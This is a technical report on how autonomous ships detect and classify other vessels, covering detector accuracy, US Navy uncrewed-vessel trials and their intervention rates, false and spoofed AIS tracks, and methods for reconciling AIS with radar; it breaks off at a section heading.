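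Software that has to find objects as well as name them can also miss an object entirely. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains that a detector discards anything that scores below a confidence threshold, so it may either give an unlisted object a known class or ignore it. If the container scores 77% as a fishing boat, a detector with a 50% threshold reports a fishing boat, and one with an 80% threshold reports nothing. The wrong class is the safer error here, because the vessel will at least keep clear of the supposed fishing boat.

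### Birds and aircraft in public image sets

The Mayflower's images are not public, but researchers have published other image collections with their class lists. *Video Processing from Electro-optical Sensors for Object Detection and Tracking* (2016) introduced one of the most widely used, the Singapore Maritime Dataset. Its makers filmed mostly from shore, and volunteers labelled the objects.

The Singapore set gives birds and aircraft the same label, "flying bird and plane". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Object Detection and Classification Based on YOLO-V5 with Improved Maritime Dataset*, count 650 objects with this label, 0.4% of about 158,000. They trained four detectors on the set, and all four had an average precision of zero for birds and aircraft.

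Kim and colleagues then deleted the class from their corrected version, SMD-Plus. They write that it contained no labelled objects, but their own count was 650. A detector trained on SMD-Plus has no correct label for a bird or a helicopter, so it can only leave the object unlabelled or put it in one of the remaining classes, which include "others".

*HMPNet* (2025), a newer set, divides images taken from ships into 12 classes: cargo ships, transport ships, freighters, workboats, passenger ferries, speedboats, cruise ships, buoys, beacons, lighthouses, islands and wind turbines. It has no class for sailing boats or fishing boats, so even a detector with a perfect score could not identify two of the types that Rule 18 treats separately.

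### Accuracy by class

Recent results show that software separates objects from water much better than it identifies them. In a 2026 competition reported by Kiefer and colleagues, teams had to outline everything in images taken from uncrewed boats. The winning entry scored 95.8 out of 100 for water, sky and fixed obstacles, but averaged 37.7 for the eight classes of separate object (boat or ship, buoy, row boat, swimmer, animal, paddle board, float and other). The score combines how accurately the software outlines objects with how often it finds and correctly names them. A swimmer labeled as a buoy counts as both a missed swimmer and a false buoy.

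The previous year's winner scored 39.4 on the same eight classes, according to *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025*. The best method across both years, which the organisers entered outside the competition, scored 43.0.

The table shows the average precision for each SMD-Plus class of the largest detector that Kim and colleagues tested, after they pasted extra copies of rare objects into the training images. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by its box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

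| Class | Labelled objects | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel or ship | 125,872 | 82.8 |
| Others | 24,993 | 14.7 |
| Boat | 14,021 | 58.2 |
| Kayak | 3,798 | 23.2 |
| Buoy | 3,657 | 80.6 |
| Ferry | 3,431 | 71.4 |
| Sailing boat | 1,926 | 99.5 |

All 566 labelled sailing boats in the test images come from one video clip, and they may well be the same boat in successive frames. The detector's high score for sailing boats is therefore poor evidence that it would recognise other yachts.

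The low score for "others" suggests that the "unknown" class may also be unreliable. Kim and colleagues reserved "others" for objects too blurred to identify, which have little in common for a network to learn. A shortage of examples does not explain the score, because "others" was the second-largest class. An "unknown" class trained on examples may recognise only objects that resemble those examples.

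Average precision does not show which classes the detector confused, and it also falls when the detector misses an object. Without the pasted copies, the same detector scored 87.8 for finding objects and 57.4 for both finding and classifying them. Part of that drop comes from averaging over classes, which gives kayaks as much weight as ships.

Labeling errors also affect these scores. In the thermal-image contest that Kiefer and colleagues report, one team raised its average precision by 2.7 points by correcting inconsistent labels for wind turbines, and no other single technique produced a larger gain.

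### Small objects and new waters

*Increasing the Efficiency of DETR for Maritime High-Resolution Images* (Yehuala, Hao and Lehtola, 2026) cites a requirement to detect vessels up to 50 metres wide at 8 nautical miles and port buoys at 1 nautical mile. In an image from NavEYE's camera, a 50-metre object at 8 nautical miles would be about five pixels wide, and a 2-metre buoy at 1 nautical mile would be less than two. Many detectors first shrink the image to 640 pixels across, which would make the 50-metre object less than two pixels wide and the buoy less than one.

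In the competition, Kiefer and colleagues likewise found the lowest detection rates among the smallest objects, which were also the most numerous. Some published scores do not reflect this weakness because they leave out such objects. For example, *A benchmark for maritime object detection with Centernet* reports a mean average precision of 74.4% on images from Finland, but the dataset it used, *ABOships-PLUS*, excludes very small objects.

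Moving to new waters changes how objects look and how common each type is. *LaRS* (2023), the image set used in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, includes more varied scenes because earlier sets came from only a few places. About three-quarters of the labelled objects in the Singapore set are in the "vessel or ship" class, whereas in the original Finnish set, *ABOShips* (2021), sailing boats make up 19.4% of objects and cargo ships only 0.38%.

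A classifier that learned those Finnish proportions as its priors would treat a sailing boat as 51 times as likely as a cargo ship before processing an image. If the image fitted a cargo ship 20 times better than a sailing boat, the classifier would still choose "sailing boat", giving it a 72% probability if those were the only two options. Networks do not learn priors this exactly, and developers can rebalance the training images, but the example shows how class proportions learned from one region can cause errors in another.

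*Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification* (2025) tested a detector's ability to find a particular boat in two sets of aerial images from Abu Dhabi. It found 97% of the target's appearances in one set and only 12% in the other. The researchers suggest that the target was often too small for the network to distinguish it from other boats. The exact figures do not carry over to a ship's view, but they show that a good result on one recording does not guarantee a good result on another.

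### Detecting objects without naming them

*Open-set object detection* (2024) compares several ways to handle unlisted objects. Out-of-distribution detection relabels each object the detector has found as known or unknown, but it does not help find objects the detector missed. Open-set detection is designed to find and label both known and unknown objects, and open-world detection also learns new classes as they appear. ORE, an early open-world method, needs some labelled examples of unknown objects to be set up properly, which partly defeats its purpose.

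A simpler approach is to detect obstacles without identifying their type. *LaRS* describes the usual maritime version, in which software labels every part of the image as water, sky or obstacle, so a floating container needs no class of its own. The 2025 competition measured how many obstacles such methods found and how many false alarms they raised. The last two columns below convert its precision and recall figures into counts for every 100 real obstacles.

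| Method | Images per second | Obstacles found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaterFormer (desktop graphics card) | 1.7 | 88 | 20 |
| RSOS-Net (small onboard device) | 85 | 68 | 34 |
| EFFNet (small onboard device) | 56 | 68 | 43 |
| eWaSR-RN50 (small onboard device) | 103 | 71 | 75 |

RSOS-Net produced less than half as many false alarms as eWaSR-RN50 but missed about three more obstacles in every 100. WaterFormer did better on both measures but was slower and needed more computing power. Its speed might be adequate for a slow vessel, since the Mayflower at 7 knots moves only about 2 metres between images. Powering a desktop graphics card continuously on a boat with solar panels would be harder.

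These figures do not separately measure performance on kinds of objects the networks had never seen, because the training and test images came from the same collection. Dropping the class also removes information that Rule 18 requires and brings back the Mayflower's problem with gulls, since a gull in front of the lens is neither water nor sky.

Another option is to use a network that links images to text, which lets people add classes in words, without a new set of labelled pictures. The third-placed entry in the 2025 contest for outlining and naming objects took this approach. It scored 32.4 for the eight object classes, against the winner's 39.4. The organisers consider the approach promising for rare objects.

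*Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) reports scores of up to 99% in simulations, but its software detects unusual behaviour in the vessel's own motion rather than unknown objects.

Even an accurate detector of unlisted objects would raise mostly false alarms if such objects were rare. Suppose it flags 95% of unlisted objects and wrongly flags 5% of listed ones, and that 1 contact in 100 is unlisted. Among 1,000 contacts, it would flag 9 or 10 of the 10 unlisted objects and about 50 of the 990 listed ones, so only about 16% of its alarms would be correct.

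The effect of those alarms depends on how the vessel responds. The Mayflower could ask a person ashore for help, according to Smart Talks with IBM, and Stanford-Clark told Ingenia that it could stop in the water as a last resort. Either response would cause little disruption in mid-ocean, where there are few contacts. Near a busy port, the vessel might encounter 1,000 contacts in a day, and the person ashore would receive an alarm about every 25 minutes.

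## Four US Navy vessels in the Pacific

In August 2023 the US Navy sent four uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) across the Pacific to test how well they could navigate by themselves alongside crewed warships. Unlike the Mayflower project, the Navy reported how many encounters with other vessels the software handled badly and how often people had to step in. None of these figures is a direct count of classification errors, but the Navy described some failures in enough detail to suggest where in the sensing chain they began.

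The vessels covered a combined 46,651 nautical miles between 7 August 2023 and 15 January 2024, according to U.S. 3rd Fleet's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes as Unmanned Surface Vessels Return to Homeport* (2024). They visited Japan and Australia and spent 25 to 50 days at sea at a time, as Commander Jeremiah Daley, who led the unit operating them, said in Breaking Defense's *Navy tests ‘tactical’ employment of unmanned ships in months-long exercise* (2024).

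### Who was aboard, and who judged

Two of the vessels, Sea Hunter and Seahawk, are 41-metre trimarans designed to sail without a crew. The other two, Ranger and Mariner, are larger conventional vessels that the Navy had converted. Mariner ran navigation software from L3Harris and the other three ran software from Leidos, according to Naval News' *US Navy Unmanned Surface Vessel division visits Australia* (2023). The Navy's totals therefore combine results from at least two systems, and an average may not accurately describe either one.

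Daley said in DefenseScoop's *Navy's robo-ship quartet completes 5-month exercise sailing the Pacific* (2024) that Sea Hunter and Seahawk had people aboard only when entering or leaving port. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Ranger and Mariner crossed the Pacific with a small civilian crew because they were still test platforms. The crew had orders to observe and to interfere only if absolutely necessary. Staff in California or on other Navy ships controlled the vessels remotely, according to Navy Times' *US Navy's four unmanned ships return from Pacific deployment* (2024).

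The Navy has not published who graded the encounters or what criteria they used. In one case the judgement came from the vessel's master, the person in charge on board. Sea Hunter and Seahawk had no master aboard at sea, so someone presumably judged their encounters from a remote display or recordings. A person on deck can notice a small boat the software missed, but a reviewer with only the vessel's own sensor data may never learn that the boat was there.

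Heistand and Payne (2025), in *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, propose a more objective method that scores encounters against a rubric. Their program uses the recorded tracks of both vessels and deducts points for passing too close, crossing ahead or changing course repeatedly. To isolate the manoeuvring software, they ran their sea tests in calm weather and let the vessel establish a stable track on the other ship first. The score is therefore a good measure of manoeuvring, but those test conditions exclude most of the perception faults that the Navy met in the Pacific.

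### The 183 encounters

Captain Scot Searles, who managed the Navy's uncrewed maritime programmes, presented the results in January 2024. He counted 183 encounters in which the COLREGs applied, about one for every 255 nautical miles sailed, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy pursuing fixes for robo-ships after observing ‘inappropriate’ interactions at sea*. The software handled more than 80% of them as expected. About half of the rest were "questionable", meaning the vessel complied with the rules but did something people had not expected. The Navy judged the vessel's behaviour inappropriate in 14 encounters. If the questionable encounters also numbered about 14, the software handled about 155, or 85%, as expected.

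Fourteen out of 183 is 7.7%. With so few encounters, the underlying rate could be noticeably higher or lower. If p is the observed share, n is the number of encounters and z is 1.96, the 95% interval (calculated by Wilson's method) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

which gives 4.6% to 12.4%. The formula assumes that the encounters were independent, and they probably were not. A single storm or a single blocked antenna can spoil several encounters in a row. If such clustering made the 183 encounters only as informative as 92 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 4% to 15%. Either way, 183 encounters are far too few to show that collisions would be rare.

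The rate also depends on where the vessels sail. Searles said that the Navy put its prototypes in diverse situations to find their limits, which would tend to raise the share of failures. But Daley said the long transits took place in "benign waters or uncontested waters", and a vessel on the open ocean usually meets one ship at a time. The share could be higher in a strait full of fishing boats.

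The Navy judged what the vessel did, not what the software had identified, so an inappropriate encounter is not the same as a classification error. Software can turn too late after classifying a contact correctly, or manoeuvre correctly after misclassifying it if the error does not change which vessel must give way. Some perception errors may also be among the questionable encounters, which Searles compared to a self-driving car braking hard on a highway because it has perceived something it needs to slow down for. The rate of classification errors could therefore be higher or lower than the 7.7%.

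None of the failures Searles described involved misclassifying a real vessel. This may mean that the error was rare, that it seldom changed the manoeuvre, or that nobody checked the labels.

### Where the failures began

DefenseScoop reports four perception problems from the Navy's deployments. Searles gave the blind spot and the rough-sea heading as examples of the 14 inappropriate encounters. The other two are more general problems that the Navy was trying to fix.

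| Problem | Stage where it began | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rain or a wave looked like a solid object | Detection | False contact |
| False contacts increased on one heading in rough seas | Detection, possibly made worse by steering | False contact |
| The vessel reacted late to a contact leaving an antenna's blind spot | Detection and tracking | Temporarily missed contact |
| The software could not match camera tracks to radar contacts | Data association | Wrong association |

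A radar normally removes most clutter from rain and waves by requiring an echo to appear several times before the software starts a track. This works well until the clutter becomes dense. Suppose the water within 1 nautical mile of a vessel is divided into about 16,700 cells, each 40 metres in range and 1 degree wide. The antenna turns once every 2.5 seconds, and the software starts a track when the same cell produces an echo in at least three of five turns. If each cell has a chance q of producing a false echo on each turn, the chance of a false track in that cell over five turns is approximately 10q³. With q at 1 in 10,000, a false track would appear somewhere in the area less than once every two years on average. With q at 1 in 100, one would appear about every 76 seconds.

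A hundredfold increase in false echoes therefore produces about a million times as many false tracks. The calculation assumes that false echoes are independent from one turn of the antenna to the next, but a wave crest or rain cell can persist over several turns, which makes false tracks even more likely. Requiring five echoes out of five would remove many false tracks, but it would also delay or lose the track of a small boat whose echo fades between waves.

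Searles said that rough seas made the vessels tend towards a particular heading, on which they detected more and more false contacts and unnecessary manoeuvres increased. He did not give a cause. The vessel's motion may have tilted the radar beam towards the waves, or the heading may have put the strongest clutter directly ahead.

Clutter ahead matters more because it gives a smaller CPA. For a stationary contact at range R and at an angle θ from the bow,

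CPA = R sin θ

If the vessel has to keep half a nautical mile from other objects, a stationary false contact 1 nautical mile away causes a manoeuvre only when it is within 30 degrees of the bow. A vessel that turns away from such clutter may therefore return to its preferred heading once the apparent danger is gone, then meet it again. Searles also said that the vessels sometimes struggled to return to an assigned area, or to a set bearing and distance from another ship, and he suspected a fault in the "feedback loop". That problem may lie in the steering software rather than in perception.

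A mast or funnel can block an antenna's view in one direction, creating a blind spot. In the case Searles described, the master followed a contact as it entered the blind spot and thought the vessel reacted too slowly when the contact came out. While a contact is hidden, the software can only predict its position from its earlier course and speed, or drop the track and start a new one when the contact reappears.

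Dangerous contacts are the most likely to stay hidden in an antenna's blind sector, because their bearing barely changes. If the autonomous vessel in the earlier crossing example had an antenna that could not detect anything between 50 and 60 degrees to starboard, the cargo ship would stay hidden for the first 13.5 minutes. It would emerge at a range of 1.5 nautical miles, less than six minutes before the closest approach. A tracker that needed the three minutes the IMO allows for a full prediction would use half of the remaining time. A second antenna elsewhere on the vessel or an occasional small change of course to check the blind sector would prevent this.

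Software that cannot match a camera track to a radar contact shows one ship as two and loses its best means of checking whether the radar contact is real. NavEYE's developers measured these matching errors directly, but the Navy has not published how often its vessels made them.

### Interventions and their rates

People intervened 157 times during the deployment. Valenti (2024), in *SAS 2024*, describes an intervention as the crew stopping the vessel. According to DefenseScoop, 109 of the interventions were unrelated to autonomy. Some were for faults in communications equipment, others for convenience, such as when an operator wanted to go faster. Searles called the other 48 "interventions of concern". Seventeen were for sensing and perception, 11 for mechanical or electrical faults, nine for manoeuvring decisions, and the rest for weather and other causes.

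Searles also gave average times between interventions, in January and again at a conference in April 2024. Multiplying each average by the corresponding count should give the total operating time, and the answers should agree if all the rates cover the same vessels and hours. They do not:

| Type of event | Count | Reported average interval | Implied total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interventions | 157 | 28 hours | 183 days |
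| Mechanical and electrical | 11 | 17 days | 187 days |
| Interventions of concern | 48 | 42 hours | 84 days |
| Sensing and manoeuvring | 26 | 4 days | 104 days |
| Autonomy in good weather | 9 | 12 days | 108 days |
| Master disabled the vessel | 13 | 8 days | 104 days |

Over 183 days, 48 interventions of concern would be one every 92 hours, less than half as often as the reported one every 42 hours. Some of the rates may cover all time under way and others only time under autonomous control, and some may leave out Sea Hunter and Seahawk. Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy* attributes the 13 disablings to safety personnel on Ranger and Mariner, so the totals near 104 days may cover only those two vessels. The Navy has not published the hours needed to check this.

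The accounts also differ on the nine manoeuvring interventions. DefenseScoop lists them separately from the 17 for sensing, while Valenti includes them in the 17. The intervals fit DefenseScoop's version better. If the two groups are separate, they total 26 interventions, which at one every four days would span 104 days, close to the 108 days implied by the nine alone. If the nine are part of the 17, the same interval gives only 68 days. *Stormy seas* (Valenti, 2024) also lists three interventions for weather and three that the Navy could not categorise. With separate groups, five of the 48 interventions are unaccounted for, compared with 14 if the nine are part of the 17.

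Sensing and manoeuvring together therefore probably account for just over half of the interventions of concern, and about two-thirds of those were for sensing.

### Whether bad weather counts

Searles regarded the failures as the purpose of the deployment. He called the 14 inappropriate encounters "our real learning" because the Navy learned from them which software to correct. This is a sensible attitude to a prototype. He said he was "still not happy with" an uncrewed ship that needs a person every two days.

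In April he said that interventions for autonomy came once every four days, but closer to once every 12 days in good weather, when the vessels were not chasing false contacts. He then used the more favourable 12-day figure to summarise the system's reliability. In *Stormy seas*, Valenti objects that the four-day figure is the right one because the vessels will have to operate in rough oceans. Valenti also reports that many industry experts think current software still has trouble telling whitecaps from obstacles.

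The objection applies to the 12-day figure but not to the whole programme, since the Navy included the 17 sensing interventions among those of concern. The 12-day figure appears to come from removing all 17 sensing interventions and dividing the same total time by the remaining nine, not from measuring performance in good weather. This method would give the correct figure for good weather only if every sensing fault happened in bad weather and manoeuvring faults were equally common in all weather. Searles said only that the sensing faults depended heavily on the weather.

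Suppose the weather was good for two-thirds of the 104 days, and that five of the sensing interventions and six of the manoeuvring ones happened on those days. The interval in good weather would be about six days instead of 12. The other 15 interventions would fall in the remaining 35 days, or one every 2.3 days. An operator planning a winter crossing would need the actual interval in bad weather, which the Navy has not published.

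### What the Navy has reported since

In January 2024 the Navy was developing two optical systems to reduce false contacts. It planned to use artificial intelligence to distinguish false contacts from real obstacles, and hoped to have prototypes of both systems on vessels for testing by the end of the year. No known public report confirms that the tests took place or gives results from either system.

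A camera can help to reject a false radar contact, but it is least useful in the weather that produces many of them. Suppose half of the radar contacts are false, the camera never shows an object where there is none, and in clear weather it detects 90% of real ships. If the camera finds nothing at a contact's position, the chance that the contact is false is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%

If heavy rain reduces the camera's detection rate to 30%, the same empty image gives only

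0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 59%

If a vessel ignored every such contact in the rain, about four in ten of them would be real ships. These rates are illustrative, but this risk is why any optical system needs to be tested in rain.

In late 2025, Leidos, which built the software on three of the four vessels, still described perception as a "substantial technical weakness" of all USVs in its article in Ocean News' *Fully Autonomous Surface Vessels*. Radar had supplied 90% of their perception input for years, despite clutter and poor coverage close to the vessel. Leidos had added cameras, but it wrote that these also fail in heavy rain, fog and high seas, and that work to improve them was continuing. A company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product, so this is fairly strong evidence that the problem had outlasted the 2024 plans.

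The Navy nevertheless decided that the technology was ready to buy. Gassler, testifying for the Navy before the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2026, said that industry investment and technological maturity were sufficient to move from government-funded prototypes to a competitive marketplace. The testimony cites years of "valuable testing" with vessels including Sea Hunter. However, *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that inconsistent Navy leadership and a focus on individual vessels had held back investment in the technologies they share, including sensors. The public version of the report omits classified details about those technologies and gives no perception results, so it neither supports nor contradicts the judgement that they are mature.

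Reports of later voyages give distances and durations but no new error rates. In 2026 Sea Hunter sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Hawaii to San Diego, according to *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026), a Leidos press release in Seapower Magazine. At the 2023–24 rate of one encounter every 255 nautical miles, it would have met about eight vessels. If 7.7% of encounters were still handled inappropriately, the chance of all eight being handled appropriately would be about 53%, so a voyage without errors would be weak evidence of improvement.

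The distance totals are also hard to compare. The press release credits Leidos vessels and software with over 200,000 nautical miles of autonomous operation, but the company's article ten months earlier claimed more than 300,000. The two figures may be based on different definitions of autonomous operation.

Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reported that a smaller Navy boat, the T38 Devil Ray, operated off California for 192 hours (eight days) in 2026 with no people aboard and no escort. That is twice the four-day interval between sensing and manoeuvring interventions in the Pacific deployment. But the boat travelled about 400 nautical miles out to sea and held its position for part of the trial, so it may have met few other vessels.

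Seahawk is now on a longer operational test. It was operating with the USS Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group by September 2026, and the group left San Diego for the Middle East late that month, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). Leidos lists autonomous perception and COLREGs compliance among the vessel's capabilities, but neither Leidos nor the Navy has published how many encounters Seahawk has had or how often people have intervened.

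## False and missing ship tracks in AIS data

The Navy's vessels sometimes reacted to rain or waves that looked like solid objects. AIS can also produce contacts where there is no ship. These false contacts are harder to dismiss than rain or waves because each comes with a name, course and speed. AIS can also show a real ship in the wrong place, and it leaves out every ship that does not transmit. An autonomous vessel therefore needs a way to respond when AIS and radar disagree.

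### Warships that were somewhere else

On 4 and 5 February 2021, AIS data falsely showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona. The Swedish Navy confirmed the error to a newspaper. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst for the monitoring organisations Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth, then searched for similar tracks and described the results in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*.

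AIS messages contain technical data that a ship's display does not show. Bergman found a pattern in this data that distinguished the false Swedish messages from genuine ones, and he searched a global AIS database for it. Between August 2020 and July 2021, nearly 100 naval vessels had at least one stretch of track with the same pattern.

He checked these tracks against satellite images taken at the same time. The Sentinel-1 satellites use radar that works through cloud and reliably detects ships longer than 50 metres. He matched images to suspect tracks of 15 vessels from seven countries, and none of the images showed a ship at the reported position. When the same vessels were sending normal messages, the images always showed a ship where AIS placed it. In one case, AIS put the 100-metre US survey ship *Bruce C. Heezen* close to two Norwegian trawlers. The image showed the trawlers, which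 were 27 and 35 metres long, but no survey ship.

If those 15 vessels were a random sample of the ones he flagged, at least 82% of the flagged vessels had false tracks, with 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because the 15 checks weren't all independent: six of the vessels were supposedly sailing together off Ireland, and a single image showed that none of them were there. The search could also find only forgeries that shared the Swedish pattern, so it may have missed others.

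Bergman did not establish how the false tracks entered the data. Shore antennas had recorded them but satellites had not, and one position near Kiel came from a receiver in Gdynia, more than 300 miles away and well beyond normal range. This suggests that somebody added the tracks to the networks that collect AIS data, rather than broadcasting them by radio. Organisers of simulated yacht races had already done this with invented yachts. However, some of the false warship positions came from nearby receivers.

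Bergman concludes that the false tracks do not directly affect collision avoidance on the water. That is true of any track that nobody broadcast, because a vessel's own receiver cannot pick it up. An autonomous vessel that gets its traffic data over a link from shore could still display such a track.

### Satellite-navigation interference in 2025 and 2026

A ship's AIS normally takes its position from a satellite-navigation receiver such as GPS. If a stronger false signal overrides the real one, the ship broadcasts the wrong position without its crew intending to. Some crews also falsify positions deliberately. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) cites a Malaysian-flagged tanker that hid its location in 2023 while handling Iranian oil.

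In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) looked for false positions in AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. Their software flagged positions on land, speeds above 60 knots, and positions more than 5 kilometres from where a ship's earlier motion would have taken it. It then looked for areas where several ships had such errors at the same time, since interference affects every receiver within range. The team found 31 of these areas, 22 of them with strong evidence of false signals. Episodes of implausible movement affected 2,663 vessels and had a median length of 40 minutes.

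These are minimum figures. The team avoided a limit below 5 kilometres because ordinary errors can reach hundreds of metres. The survey therefore cannot show how often AIS is wrong by 500 metres, as it was in the earlier NavEYE example.

Interference increased after the war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026. By 10 March, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant ships in the region, had counted more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours, according to gCaptain. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reports that interference affected roughly 1,100 ships, some of which appeared on AIS at airports or over a nuclear power plant.

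UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a naval office that collects reports from merchant ships, gives later figures in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026). It received 618 reports of interference from the start of the year to 28 August, only 24 of them in the last 30 days. In the final week alone, it counted 26,358 anomalies in AIS data. The small number of recent reports does not mean that the interference had nearly stopped, because crews report voluntarily and the two figures measure different things.

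The problem also occurs far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an incident on 29 January 2026 involving seven ships approaching Long Beach.

A collision in the Gulf of Oman on 17 June 2025 may be connected to interference. The tanker *Front Eagle* turned sharply to starboard and collided with another tanker, the *Adalynn*. A 2026 report by the UK's Royal Institute of Navigation links the collision to interference, according to GeoGarage (2026). Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* confirms interference in the area at the time, and Lloyd's List reported that it had affected the *Front Eagle*'s AIS.

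But the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to a "navigational misjudgment" by one of the vessels (Al Shouk, 2025). Reuters' *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says* reports that the ministry did not link the collision to interference. The *Front Eagle*'s owner also called the collision a navigational incident. The ministry's finding was preliminary, and no final investigation report is known, so the cause remains uncertain. AIS replays show the two ships turning towards each other, but interference could have distorted the replays too.

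The grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia* in the Red Sea in May 2025 is more clearly linked to false AIS tracks. Before the ship ran aground, its AIS track jumped onto a false straight line. Raymaker and colleagues found false tracks from January 2025 along the same latitude, to five decimal places of a degree.

### AIS without a radar echo

The COLREGs do not rank AIS against radar. The responses suggested here follow from geometry and from Rule 7, which requires vessels to assume a risk of collision exists if there is any doubt.

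When AIS reports a ship and the radar shows nothing there, the software should first work out whether the radar ought to detect it. Suppose that 99% of AIS contacts really are where AIS puts them, and that the radar detects a large ship at this range 99% of the time. If there is no echo, the chance that the ship is there falls to

(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01) = 50%

For a small plastic boat that the radar detects only half the time, the same calculation gives 98%, so the missing echo is very weak evidence. In both cases the vessel should keep the contact on its list, mark it as unconfirmed, and pass well clear if there is room. If it cannot avoid everything, it should give priority to avoiding objects that the radar or camera has confirmed. It should not rely on an unconfirmed ship to give way.

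The software should also look for the ship's echo away from its reported position. Bergman puts the usual range of a shore antenna at about 60 miles at most, so if a vessel's own receiver picks up a ship reporting a position 1,000 miles away, the ship is almost certainly nearby and the position is wrong. Any echo without a matching AIS report could belong to it.

### A radar echo without AIS

A radar echo with no matching AIS signal may be clutter, but once the radar has tracked it steadily, the autonomous vessel should avoid it without waiting for an AIS broadcast, because many real vessels never send one. Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world’s industrial fishing vessels are hidden* reports that when AIS data was compared with satellite images from 2017 to 2021, about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data.

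Fishing boats and yachts are less likely to transmit AIS than cargo ships, so a contact that isn't transmitting is more likely to be one that a power-driven vessel must give way to under Rule 18. However, it is not necessarily small. In the last week of August 2026, UKMTO counted 204 passages through the Strait of Hormuz by combining AIS with other sources, but its breakdown based on AIS alone covers only about 59. The ships making the other 145 passages (71%) had apparently switched off their AIS or were sending unusable positions. Most of the ships that appeared on AIS were tankers, and many of those that did not probably were too.

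The software should therefore leave the class as "unknown" until a camera can identify the contact. If there is room, the vessel can change course slightly before any risk of collision exists, so the software doesn't have to decide which vessel must give way.

### An AIS position 500 metres from the echo

An AIS report 500 metres from a radar echo could come from the same ship or from a different one. In NavEYE's ferry test, the position error was 87 metres for AIS and 215 metres for radar. If those errors are random and independent, a report and an echo from the same ship would be more than 500 metres apart about 1% of the time. A vessel that tracks dozens of ships for hours will encounter gaps this large.

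The software should calculate the CPA from both positions and plan for the smaller result. In the earlier crossing example, the cargo ship would pass at 470 metres. If that figure comes from AIS, the actual passing distance is about 90 metres if the echo is 500 metres further north, or about 860 metres if it is 500 metres further south. Averaging the two positions with most of the weight on AIS, as NavEYE does at long range, would hide the difference.

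Radar is the better guide to where the object is, because it measures range and bearing directly from the autonomous vessel. AIS gives a latitude and longitude, which the software has to compare with its own position. If r is the other ship's true position relative to the autonomous vessel, e_c is the error in the other ship's reported position, and e_o is the error in the autonomous vessel's own, the software calculates

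r_AIS = r + e_c − e_o

If interference shifts the reported positions of the autonomous vessel and another ship by the same distance in the same direction, the errors cancel, and AIS agrees with radar even though both ships are in the wrong place on the chart. If only the autonomous vessel's position is wrong, every AIS contact is offset from its radar echo by the same distance in the same direction. If false signals put both ships at the same point, r_AIS is zero and the software reports a collision. Raymaker and colleagues found that AIS showed many ships near Israel at the same Jordanian airport.

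Radar displays also depend partly on satellite navigation. JMIC (2025) received reports of interference affecting charts, AIS and the equipment that plots radar targets, because all use satellite positions. The range and bearing of the raw echo do not depend on those positions, so the software should store both before converting anything to latitude and longitude.

A camera can settle some of these cases. At 5 kilometres, an offset of 500 metres across the line of sight is about 157 pixels on NavEYE's camera, so the image should show which position has a ship. If the offset is along the line of sight, the ship's waterline moves by less than half a pixel, too little to distinguish the two positions in the image.

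### Wide and narrow gates

The software pairs each AIS report with the nearest echo inside a gate, which is the largest mismatch it allows. Suppose interference puts a coaster's AIS position 500 metres east of its echo, and a fishing boat without AIS is 700 metres east of the coaster, on the same course and at the same speed. The fishing boat is then only 200 metres from the reported position. If the gate allows a mismatch of that size, the software pairs the coaster's report with the fishing boat's echo.

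| Gate | Coaster alone | Fishing boat also there |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Two tracks for one ship | Three tracks for two vessels |
| 300 m | Two tracks for one ship | Fishing boat gets the coaster's identity |
| 1,000 m | One correct track | Fishing boat gets the coaster's identity |

No gate works in both situations. The narrow gate creates an extra ship, while the wide gate gives the fishing boat the wrong identity. The second error is harder to notice because the display shows the correct number of vessels.

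Time can help separate the cases. Two vessels making 10 knots on courses 5 degrees apart move about 27 metres relative to each other every minute, while a constant AIS error keeps the report and its echo the same distance apart. The software can leave the report unpaired until the pattern is clear. Multiple hypothesis tracking, one of the older methods compared with NavEYE, works similarly. But according to *NavEYE*, such statistical methods depend on assumptions about noise and movement and perform markedly worse when traffic is dense or ships are manoeuvring. They also cannot separate two boats that stay side by side.

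Simpler rules are no safer. Software that always accepts AIS positions will steer around a ship's false position and may hit the real ship. Software that ignores every AIS report without a matching radar echo will miss ships hidden from the radar by a headland or another vessel, as well as emergency transmitters on people in the water. It will also lose the identities of many ships that the radar has detected, because matching can fail, and NavEYE missed one true pair in five.

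### Wrong names and ship types

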